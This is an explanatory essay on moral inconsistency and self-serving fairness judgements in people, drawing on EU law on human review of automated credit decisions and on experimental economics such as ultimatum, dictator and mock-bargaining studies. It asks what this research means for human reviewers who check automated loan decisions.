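# Moral inconsistency in human decision-makers and what it means for human review of automated decisions

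## Human review of automated decisions and what counts as moral inconsistency

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks a machine's decision and has the power to change or stop it. Lending is a typical case. A woman applies for a loan, and the bank's software estimates from her records how likely she is to repay, then refuses her. She asks for a human review. A bank employee, the reviewer, can let the refusal stand or override it by making a different decision. He sees that she missed three payments two years ago, during an illness, and has to decide whether it is fair to hold them against her.

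People can answer such a question inconsistently. The same reviewer might excuse the missed payments on Monday but not on Thursday, or only when the file emphasizes the illness more than the debt. He might also be more forgiving in a month when he is short of his lending target. If people judge inconsistently, especially when they have something to gain, why should we trust them to check automated decisions?

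### What the law asks of a reviewer

European law gives the rejected applicant more than one route to a reviewer. The oldest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, people have a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or other significant effects on them. A company may still automate fully if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person expressly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject* requires it to offer "human intervention on the part of the controller" and to let the person state her view and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that decides what happens to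 the data, in this case the bank, so the reviewer is on the side of the party that refused her. According to guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, the reviewer also needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data thoroughly.

Article 22 covers only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for lenders to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to pay. A woman anonymised as OQ failed to get credit after SCHUFA passed on information about her, and SCHUFA then declined to explain how it had calculated her score, citing trade secrets, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making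 rulings*. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse credit "in almost all cases". According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, this finding is why the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision. On that reasoning, an employee who nearly always follows the score does not make the decision a human one.

A newer right applies to loans. Under Article 18(8) of the EU's revised consumer credit directive, as reproduced by Lawplayer, consumers whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed with automated processing can demand a clear explanation, give their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, again from the lender itself. The deadline for national rules was 20 November 2026. Germany's new credit law applies from that day, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*,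 while Spain had not passed a reform by then, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. For "high-risk" systems, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires the maker to supply the system in a form that enables the person overseeing it to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

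These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule. The National Law Review reports that the start date for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

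Automation bias is the only human weakness that Article 14 names. Neither article deals with a reviewer who decides similar cases differently, or whose bonus depends on the outcome. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the provision on automation bias for focusing on the makers of AI systems and neglecting design and context as causes of over-reliance.

Sterz and colleagues, cited in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), propose stricter conditions. They consider oversight effective only if the overseer understands the system, has the self-control to act on his own judgement, has the power to intervene, and shares the goals of the oversight. A loan reviewer who lets his lending target sway his decisions fails the last condition, however well the bank has trained him. Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish setups in which a person can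 only halt the machine from those in which the person's answer becomes the output. Loan review is the second kind, so any inconsistency in the reviewer's judgement directly affects the decision.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three arguments in the literature that tie human oversight to fairness: a person may catch the machine's biases and errors, can answer for the result where a machine cannot, and can bring empathy and attention to circumstances. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He traces the appeal of oversight to an old dilemma in public offices, where officials must treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to the individual case. The same dilemma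 makes a reviewer's consistency hard to measure, since the job may require treating two applicants differently.

### Four forms of moral inconsistency

Moral inconsistency means making different moral judgements, or acting differently, in cases with no morally relevant difference. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron, 2024) gives two reasons for it: moral principles can conflict, and people apply and enforce them selectively. A reviewer torn between leniency towards the sick and fairness towards those who paid on time may decide similar cases differently on different days, with no ulterior motive. A reviewer who remembers the strict rule only when a refusal suits him enforces it selectively.

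The term covers at least four different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Someone can judge two equivalent cases differently. For example, a reviewer might approve a file that reads "paid nine instalments out of ten" but not one that reads "missed one instalment in ten". *Fallible but improvable* (2026), an experimental study, measured this inconsistency using five pairs of morally equivalent cases, which participants rated on a six-point scale. The gap between the two answers in a pair ranges from 0 to 5, and the five gaps add up to a score from 0 (fully consistent) to 25. A participant scores 3 if they answer 2 and 5 on one pair and give matching answers within each of the other four.

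A person's answers and conduct can also vary between occasions. Response instability is how often people change their answer when a researcher shows them the same case again. In *Moral inconsistency*, a review of a programme of psychological research, Effron and Helgason (2023) argue that people convince themselves they have a licence to misbehave, sometimes because they behaved well earlier. A reviewer who has granted three hardship requests in the morning may feel entitled to be curt with the fourth applicant. The chapter, published in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, treats temptation as a separate source of inconsistency.

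The reviewer may also judge himself more leniently than others, as when he shrugs off his own late credit card bills but counts the applicant's against her. Or he may act against a standard he professes, as when he tells colleagues that illness should never count against anyone, then upholds a refusal based on it. Both are called moral hypocrisy. *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2023) likewise distinguishes a clash between attitude and behaviour from a clash between two attitudes or between two behaviours. But Effron and Helgason argue that people condemn inconsistency as hypocrisy only if they think the other person is enjoying an "undeserved moral benefit", so a good deal of inconsistency may pass without complaint.

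Reviewers judge other people's conduct, and Effron and Helgason highlight three factors in the inconsistency of such judgements: motivation, imagination and repetition. People condemn or condone partly based on what they believe might have happened, and Effron argues that this makes inconsistency easier. A reviewer inclined to refuse can imagine that the applicant would have missed her payments even in good health. He can do this for one applicant and not for the next, and neither file will contain evidence that he was wrong.

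People may not notice their own moral inconsistency. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with samples representative of the UK population (814 and 1,623 people), reported in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* They found that people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgements than in their own, so researchers have good reason to calculate inconsistency from people's answers instead of asking them whether they are consistent.

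### Disagreement, relevant differences and noise

Two reviewers who decide the same file differently may each be consistent. One may hold that illness excuses a missed payment and the other that it does not, and each may apply his view to every file. Their different decisions show that they disagree, not that either is inconsistent. The applicant's outcome still depends on which reviewer happens to get her file, so one can fairly call the bank as a whole inconsistent.

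Responding to a relevant difference between cases is not inconsistent either. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. The teacher gives no extension to another student who has the same marks but no such burden.

It is difficult to say which differences between cases are morally relevant, and in an experiment the researcher usually decides. Suppose a study treats harming someone and failing to prevent the same harm as equivalent, and a participant condemns the first more severely. The participant may be inconsistent, or he may hold a principle that the researcher does not share but that respectable moral philosophers defend. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating an identical case, though a participant may have changed his mind for good reasons in between. They can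 also change only who profits from the verdict, since few people would defend their own gain as a reason for thinking something fair.

Inconsistent judgements can also differ in their statistical pattern. Noise is unsystematic variation between judgements, while bias is error that leans in one direction. Imagine that the right compensation for a wronged customer is €100. One reviewer awards €80 every time. Another, given the same case on three occasions, awards €80, €100 and €120. The first has a bias of −€20 and no noise; the second has no bias, and his awards have a standard deviation of about €16. A common measure of total error, the mean squared error, combines the two:

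mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation. The first reviewer's error is 400 and the second's is about 267, so the first is less accurate despite being perfectly consistent. A reviewer can be consistent or correct without being both.

Noise is also easier to detect than bias, because it shows up in repeated judgements even if nobody knows the right answer. Detecting bias requires a benchmark, which moral questions often lack. Researchers who study fairness frequently use the judgements of people with nothing to gain as their benchmark.

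### The games and designs behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on fairness comes from simple games played for money. In the dictator game, one participant, the dictator, receives a sum such as €10 and decides how much of it to pass to a second participant, who has no say. A dictator who passes *x* euros keeps 10 − *x*.

The ultimatum game adds a veto to the dictator game. A proposer offers a responder *x* out of the €10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − *x* and the responder gets *x*. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who turns down €2 gives up that money to stop the proposer keeping €8. This sacrifice is a fairness cost, which is what a person gives up, usually money, to obtain or restore an outcome he considers fair. The proposer's motives are harder to infer than the dictator's, because a generous offer may come from fairness or from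 fear of rejection, and the dictator's offer can't be rejected.

The spectator design separates judgement from self-interest. Two people earn money at a task, and then either one of them or a third person divides the total between the two earners. An earner who makes the division is called a stakeholder, because his own payoff depends on it. The third person is called a spectator and receives the same pay whatever he decides.

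Suppose Anna transcribes 30 pages and Ben transcribes 10. The experimenter sets their pay per page at random, and Anna gets €1 while Ben gets €5. They have earned €30 and €50, so they have €80 to divide. Three fairness ideals, or rules for dividing earnings, lead to three different splits.

| Fairness ideal | Rule | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal shares | €40 | €40 |
| Meritocratic | In proportion to pages transcribed | €60 | €20 |
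| Libertarian | Leave earnings as they fell | €30 | €50 |

Anna does best under the meritocratic rule and Ben under the libertarian one, and each can defend a favourite on principle, so we learn little from one division by one person. But if people are assigned to the two positions at random, and those in Anna's tend to call the meritocratic split fair while those in Ben's prefer to leave earnings alone, their position has influenced their judgement. Judgement is self-serving when a person's view of what is fair or right shifts towards what benefits them. Spectators, who face the same division but have no money at stake, provide the comparison. The experimenter has to ask people what they think is fair as well as watch what they take, because a stakeholder who takes €60 may know that it is too much. A bank's reviewer is not exactly a spectator or a stakeholder, because the loan is not his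 money but his pay or his standing with his manager may depend on what he decides.

Experiments differ in whether the money is real. With real stakes, the experimenter pays participants according to their choices, or according to one choice drawn at random at the end. With hypothetical stakes, participants say what they would do or what would be right, and a generous answer costs them nothing. Researchers can use hypothetical cases to learn which principles people endorse and to ask about situations that would be unethical to stage, such as choosing who gets a hospital bed, but these cases are weak evidence of what anyone would give up for those principles.

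The last design choice is whom to compare with whom. In a comparison between persons, the researcher randomly assigns each participant one version of a case and compares the groups. If 60% approve a loan under one wording and 40% under the other, the wording evidently matters, but the figures do not show how many individuals are inconsistent. It could be as few as 20%, if everyone else would answer the same way under both wordings, or it could be everyone, if 60% would approve only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second. Even if the two groups had identical approval rates, just as many people could be switching, in opposite directions.

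A within-person comparison gives each participant both versions of a case, so it measures each individual's inconsistency, as the 25-point score in *Fallible but improvable* does. However, a participant who recognises the second version may repeat their first answer to look consistent. The study would then understate how unevenly they would have judged two files that reached them weeks apart. Much depends on the layout, so *Fallible but improvable* showed some participants the paired cases on separate screens and others both cases on one screen.

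## What people will pay for a fair outcome in money games

In the ultimatum and dictator games, participants can give up money to make the outcome fairer, and the experimenter can measure how much they give up. Economists have run such experiments since the early 1980s, and most participants give up something. The amount depends on whether the unequal division hurts them, benefits them or affects only other people.

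### Victims, beneficiaries and onlookers

Proposers usually offer close to half the money, and responders often reject low offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who knew this would offer next to nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from experiments in several countries. About 71% were between 40% and 50% of the total, and only about 4% were very low, mostly below 20%. Responders reject offers of 20% or less more than half the time, and offers of 30% quite often, according to the literature summary in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013). *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*, a study with 715 players, puts the usual rejection rate for offers under 20% at about half.

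Proposers are generous partly out of caution. Novakova and Flegr describe an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, who had proposers divide chips instead of cash and varied what the chips were worth. Many proposers offered a share that would look fair to the responder but wasn't.

In the dictator game, the giver doesn't have to fear rejection, and average giving falls to around 20% of the sum, though few people give that amount. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, which Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and the rest gave something in between. In another, by Andreoni and Miller, about 40% gave nothing and 40% gave half. Almost nobody gave more than half in either experiment.

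The onlooker is in the position closest to a loan reviewer's, since the reviewer loses no money of his own when a bank treats an applicant unfairly. In the third-party punishment game that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied in 2004, an onlooker watches a dictator divide money with a recipient. He can then spend some of his own money to reduce the dictator's earnings, and he gets nothing in return. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, interpret such punishment as a way of enforcing a norm, beyond any wish to change the offender's immediate incentives.

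People seem less concerned about a stranger when their own share is also in question. Güth and van Damme added a third player to the ultimatum game who received part of the money but had no say. Responders cared mainly about equity towards themselves. Novakova and Flegr report that the third player's share had no significant effect on how often responders rejected offers.

### How one set of preferences produces different behaviour

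It is tempting to call someone inconsistent if he rejects a mean offer and then makes one himself. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a single, unchanging set of preferences can produce both decisions. Their model gives each outcome a score, called its utility, and assumes that a person chooses the option with the highest score. For two people, if person *i* receives *x*ᵢ and the other person receives *x*ⱼ, the score is:

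Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is the person's own money. The second applies only when he has less than the other person, and α (alpha) measures how much he dislikes that. The third applies only when he has more, and β (beta) measures how much he dislikes that. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as they mind being ahead.

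Suppose there are 10 units to divide, and take a man with α = 1 and β = 0.2. As a responder, he gets an offer of *s* units, which is less than half. If he accepts, he has *s*, the proposer has 10 − *s*, and he is behind by 10 − 2*s*. His score is:

U = s − 1 × (10 − 2s) = 3s − 10

If he rejects, both get nothing and his score is 0. Accepting scores less than 0 whenever *s* is below 3.33, so he rejects 3 units, which would score −1, and accepts 4, which scores 2. For any α, the lowest acceptable share of the total is α/(1 + 2α).

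Now make him the dictator. If he gives away *s* units, he keeps 10 − *s* and is ahead by 10 − 2*s*:

U = (10 − s) − 0.2 × (10 − 2s) = 8 − 0.6s

Giving away one unit costs him 1 and shrinks his lead by 2, which is worth 2β to him. His score falls by 0.6 for each unit he gives away, so he gives nothing. He would share only if β were above 0.5. As a proposer facing someone just like himself, and dealing in whole units, he would offer 4, because the other person would refuse 3. With the same two numbers throughout, he could reject an offer of 3 units, leave a stranger with nothing and offer a third person 4, which might look inconsistent to someone watching him.

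In the model, he may also punish someone for treating a stranger badly, but only because doing so improves his own score. With more than two players, the model averages his dislike of being behind or ahead over all the others. Suppose a dictator has kept all 10 units, the recipient has none, and he is an onlooker with 5. He can pay 1 unit to take 3 from the dictator. If he does nothing, his score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. If he pays, he has 4, the dictator has 7, and his score is 4 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, so he pays. But if he starts with 10 units himself, paying lowers his score from 9.0 to 7.9, so he doesn't punish the dictator, even though the recipient is treated just as badly. Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion self-centred, because a person compares himself with each of the others and does not care about inequality between them. Fehr and Wu suggest that onlookers punish to uphold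 a norm, a motive that the formula leaves out.

The rules of the game can change behaviour as much as a player's role does. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer faced several responders, and a random draw decided which of those who accepted would get the offer. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had dropped to 15%. Refusing a low offer produces an equal outcome only if nobody else accepts it. A responder who expects someone else to accept can't prevent the inequality, so he may as well try to get the money himself. The same responders might have seemed strongly committed to fairness in the ordinary ultimatum game.

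So differences in behaviour are weak evidence that someone's values have changed. But stable preferences are not necessarily impartial. The man in the example minds being one unit behind five times as much as being one unit ahead. His choices are predictable, but if his own gain is not a morally relevant difference, he still treats like cases differently. The model also doesn't describe whether he thinks a split of 10 and 0 is fair, and he might take the money knowing that it isn't.

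The formula wrongly predicts that dictators will give either half or nothing, except for the rare person whose β is exactly 0.5. In the Forsythe experiment, 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and, to fix it, suggest that people may dislike a large lead disproportionately more than a small one. A dictator would then give until his lead no longer bothered him enough to give more.

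### Testing the same people in several games

Fehr and Schmidt had compared different groups of people playing different games, and they proposed testing the same people in several. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) did this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, with 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, none of whom studied economics. Each student played four games, taking both roles in games that had two, and learned nothing about the other players' decisions until the end. The researchers then drew one game at random and paid everyone according to its outcome. They dropped 11 students whose answers did not yield a clear α or β, which left 61.

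To measure α, they asked the students which offers out of £20 they would accept. Someone who accepts £7 but refuses £6 is roughly indifferent at £6.50, which gives an α of about 0.93. To measure β, they used a modified dictator game with 21 choices. In each, the dictator could take £20 and leave the other person nothing, or choose an equal split, which rose from £0 each to £20 each over the 21 choices. Someone who first prefers the equal split at £11 each gives up £9 to avoid being ahead, and has a β of about 0.48. On average, the students switched at roughly that point. Two of the 61 chose nothing for both over £20 for themselves, while about 10% took £20 and left the other person nothing even when the alternative was £20 each.

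The results looked good for the model as long as nobody asked who had done what. Students with a β above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game whatever they expect the responder to do. There were 33 such students, and 29 students offered half. But they were often not the same students:

| Student's β | Offered half | Offered less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Below 0.5 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
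| All | 29 | 30 | 59 |

The table omits two students who offered more than half, which the model cannot explain at any β. The model predicted that 33 students would offer half, but 15 of them did not. The total number of equal offers was still close to the prediction because 11 students with a low β also offered half. Their offers are consistent with the model, since a selfish proposer may offer half for fear of rejection. Blanco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rate of equal offers among the 33 students (55%) and the rate among those with a low β (42%).

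The public-good game gave a similar result. Two players each decide how much of £10 to put into a common pot. Each pound contributed pays both players 70p, so contributing helps the pair but costs the contributor 30p. The model predicts that students with a β below 0.3 contribute nothing. There were 20 such students, which is again close to the 17 who contributed nothing, but only 7 students were in both groups. The other 13 students with a β below 0.3 all contributed.

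A theory can therefore get the proportions right in every game while being wrong about most individuals. As with the two loan wordings, comparing group totals cannot show that people switched choices if equal numbers switched in each direction.

The model did the reverse in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the second player sees whether the first cooperated, and can then either cooperate too or take a larger payoff at the first player's expense. After the first player cooperated, the model predicted 20 defections and there were 38. But β did help predict who would defect. Of the 20 students with a low β, 16 defected, compared with 22 of the other 41.

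These results don't establish that the students' preferences changed from game to game. Blanco and colleagues found practically no correlation between α and β (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 students minded being ahead more than being behind, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. But a person can have a high α and a low β without being inconsistent, because the two measure different preferences. The failed predictions in the table are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because there the researchers used a person's answer in one game to predict the same person's decision in another.

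Even then, each student played each game only once, and noise in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is how well it agrees with itself on repetition. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.3. The experiment has no repeated answers from which to estimate the actual reliabilities.

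Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some decisions were correlated. Students who returned a favour in the prisoner's dilemma tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and to contribute more to the common pot (0.41). About a third of the students were also consistent in a simpler way than the model requires. Nine offered half, cooperated in both positions of the prisoner's dilemma and gave at least half to the pot, while eleven did none of these things.

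Blanco and colleagues conclude that different games bring out different motives, such as a dislike of inequality or a wish to return kindness, and that a person who shows one motive strongly may not show another strongly. They note that earlier studies found fairly consistent choices when people played several versions of a single game. These findings suggest caution about applying results from one setting to another. A bank that picked its loan reviewers for their generosity in a dictator game would learn little about how they would review loans.

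Preferences can also shift with experience. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* used a modified ultimatum game in which participants responded to offers from strangers before and after learning about another person's preferences. It found that people can acquire a dislike of inequality this way, including inequality in their own favour. If so, α and β at least partly reflect habits picked up from others.

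### When more money is at stake

The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that the lowest share a person accepts does not depend on the total being divided, even though refusing a small sum like €2 on principle costs little. Someone with an α of 1 insists on at least a third whether the total is €10 or €10,000, because the formula for the minimum share, α/(1 + 2α), does not include the total.

For years, experiments seemed to show that raising the stakes didn't change behaviour, but they were small and could easily have missed a modest effect. Researchers in the United States raised the total from $10 to $100 and found no significant change. In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron multiplied the stakes by about 40, up to about three months' income according to Fehr and Schmidt. Offers stayed about as high, though there were only 37 at the higher stake.

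Novakova and Flegr used a questionnaire to study much larger sums. They asked 524 biology students in Prague what they would offer in each game, and what they would accept, for totals from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns (about $1 to $10,000).

| Total to divide | Dictator's gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 | 28.3% | 45.8% | 41.9% |
| About $10 | 27.9% | 43.4% | 37.9% |
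| About $100 | 24.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| About $1,000 | 23.6% | 38.7% | 33.4% |
| About $10,000 | 23.3% | 37.2% | 30.1% |

All three shares fell as the total grew. In the formula, a lowest acceptable share of 41.9% corresponds to an α of about 2.6, and 30.1% to about 0.76, so a fixed α cannot account for these answers. The decline was much the same among students who answered for all five totals and those who answered for only one, so the students were not simply reacting to seeing the amounts rise.

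As the stakes rose, students said they would refuse smaller percentages but much larger sums. On average, they would turn down anything under about 42 cents of the $1 and anything under about $3,000 of the $10,000. The stakes were hypothetical, so the answers show only that people *expect* their commitment to fairness to weaken slowly as it costs them more money, and they may overestimate how much they would refuse.

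Evidence with real money suggests a steeper fall. In an Indian study by Andersen and colleagues, which Novakova and Flegr summarise, the largest total to be split was 20,000 rupees (about $410), slightly more than an average year's income in the area. As the stakes rose, proposers offered smaller shares and responders rejected less often. Almost all offers were below 30% at every stake, probably in large part because the researchers had sent proposers a message saying that the rational decision was the lowest possible positive offer. Low offers are rare in most ultimatum experiments, so the study usefully recorded plenty of reactions to them.

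Novakova and Flegr cite Engel's meta-analysis of the dictator game, a statistical summary of many earlier experiments. In the studies that varied the stakes, Engel found that dictators kept a larger share when the sum was larger, but the stakes explained only about 3.6% of the variation. In the Prague data, the stakes explained about 1%. The differences between people are far larger than the effect of the sum on the average.

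### Paying to make a machine fair

People will sometimes pay more for fairness if they think someone or something is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had online participants respond to 24 ultimatum offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told one group that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the control group nothing about training.

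Among the 213 people analyzed in the first experiment, those who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The two groups treated higher offers alike. The people training an AI may have been acting in their own interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. A second experiment therefore included a group whose AI would face only other people. That group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and its rejection rate did not differ significantly from that of people training an AI they would face themselves.

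Participants lost very little money by refusing an offer. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so refusing a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and with 24 rounds in the draw the expected loss was under a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled with more to lose, and that participants may have helped strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them. The training groups also saw a webcam icon in every round, while the control group did not, so some people in the training groups may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched.

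*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), by the same researchers, reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI the habits they wanted it to have. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis (WashU). Someone who accepts $3 in one condition and refuses it in the other may still be consistent, because a refusal that trains an AI may affect people who come later. But the difference means developers can't assume that people decide the same way during training as they would otherwise. A bank's reviewers, for example, may override its software differently if they are told that their overrides will be used to retrain it.

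People may also hold a machine to a different standard when it plays on someone's behalf. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) asked participants how socially appropriate various decisions were when a person made them and when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, made them for that person. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common answer in their group, so their answers measure what they believe others approve of, which is closer to a norm than to a private opinion.

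In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven ways a dictator could split £10. They considered an equal split the most appropriate for both human and machine dictators. But they rated the machine lower for eight of the splits, including the equal one. The largest gap, for giving away £4, was about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US about rejecting ultimatum offers. Participants found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. They found it more acceptable to reject the model's offer only when the offer was generous, giving the responder more than half. The abstract's claim that it is more appropriate to reject offers from machines than from humans therefore holds only for generous offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a machine being unfair to the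 person it works for. Participants had no general objection to a language model rejecting offers on someone's behalf, so they seem willing to let a machine enforce fairness as well as be subject to it.

These are ratings, and people may behave differently. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people did reject low offers more often when the offers came from an AI, and rejected high offers from an AI less often. That experiment used repeated rounds, while the ratings concerned a single encounter.

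### Small sums, strangers and no professional duty

Most of the real-money results come from people playing for small sums against someone they will never meet. The Royal Holloway students earned £11 on average for about 50 minutes. Anonymity helps the researcher by ruling out favours between friends and worries about reputation, but it also removes much of what makes people behave well or badly at work. Giving in the laboratory can also depend on small details of the experiment. List found that dictators became less generous when they could also take money from the other player, as Niszczota and Antoniou note. Levitt and List have argued that the dictator game itself prompts people to give, partly because an experimenter is in charge.

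The money is also usually a gift from the experimenter, so nobody has a better claim to it than anybody else. In *The Flexible Fairness* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2013), 67 students in Beijing first earned the money by judging which half of a screen contained more dots. They believed they had a human partner, but a computer program controlled both the partner and the feedback. The students kept more when they were told they had outperformed the partner, and accepted unequal offers more readily when told they had done worse, so an equal split no longer seemed the obvious fair answer. They also gave performance more weight when it favoured them, a first sign that people's own position can influence what they call fair. Loan files often contain similar grounds for a stronger or weaker claim, such as years of on-time payments, missed payments or illness.

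Fehr and Wu add that the design of the games determines in advance that a player compares himself with the other player. At work, the institution strongly influences whom people compare. A reviewer might compare the applicant with the last person he approved, with the bank's average customer or with himself at her age, and the same refusal could look fair or unfair depending on the comparison.

A loan reviewer also has to follow a lending policy, answer to a manager and may have a legal duty to consider what the applicant says, whereas a dictator in a money game can keep the money without breaking a rule or owing anyone an explanation. Some experiments on human review do charge people a fee for correcting an unfair allocation, but a bank reviewer who overrides a decision is more likely to face half an hour of paperwork and an awkward conversation.

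## Fairness judgements by people who stand to gain or lose

Researchers test whether self-interest changes what people consider fair, and not only what they take, by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing only what the person judging it stands to gain or lose.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a simple version that Messick and Sentis published in 1979. Students imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, then said how much the second person should be paid. Those who imagined working the ten hours themselves asked for $35.24 on average, while those who imagined someone else working them suggested $30.29. Equal pay would have been $25 and pay in proportion to hours about $35.71, so the first group asked for nearly the full proportional amount and the second chose an amount about halfway between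 the two. Either answer could be defended on principle, but the $4.95 gap shows that the students' judgements depended partly on whether they imagined receiving the money themselves.

### One lawsuit read from two sides

In the 1990s, Babcock, Loewenstein and their collaborators ran a mock lawsuit adapted from an actual trial over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the plaintiff demanded $100,000. Two participants, one playing the plaintiff and one the defendant, read the same 27 pages of background and testimony, and each knew that the other had the same pages. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each lost $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the $30,560 that a real judge had awarded after reading the same materials, an amount neither side knew. The final balance determined the participants'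 pay or, in some versions, part of their course grade.

Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and stated what settlement would be fair. Babcock and colleagues report that plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Konow (2000) adds in *Fair Shares* that the two sides also disagreed about what was fair, each in its own favour. After negotiating, participants remembered more arguments for their own side and considered those arguments more important.

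Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, then varied when participants learned their role. One group knew it before reading the file. The other group learned it only after reading the file, guessing the award and naming a fair settlement. According to Konow, pairs in the second group were more likely to agree about the award and the fair settlement, and they reached a deal more often and more quickly. Both groups bargained for the same stakes, so much of the disagreement must have arisen while people were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. A bank's reviewer is like the first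 group, because he knows whom he works for before he opens the file.

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Participants who were told about it expected their opponents to show it but considered themselves immune, and the gap stayed as wide as before. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students bargain for points towards their grade, and asked about half of the pairs to make this list before guessing the award. All participants had an incentive to guess accurately. Among pairs who made no list, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 35% failed to settle. Among those who made one, the average gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle.

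Some of that improvement may have come from the instructions, which told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and defendants that awards are often higher. Participants could have adjusted their guesses in the suggested direction without thinking harder about the case. The reported gap is also between guesses about the judge's award, so the two sides may still have disagreed just as much about what was fair.

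Experienced negotiators show a similar pattern. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which districts were comparable to their own for setting salaries. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) reports that the union presidents picked better-paying districts than the board presidents did. The two sides differed more where salaries in neighbouring districts varied more, which gave each side more convenient examples to choose from. Districts where they differed more had also been much more likely to have strikes, although bad labour relations could have caused both the strikes and the disagreement.

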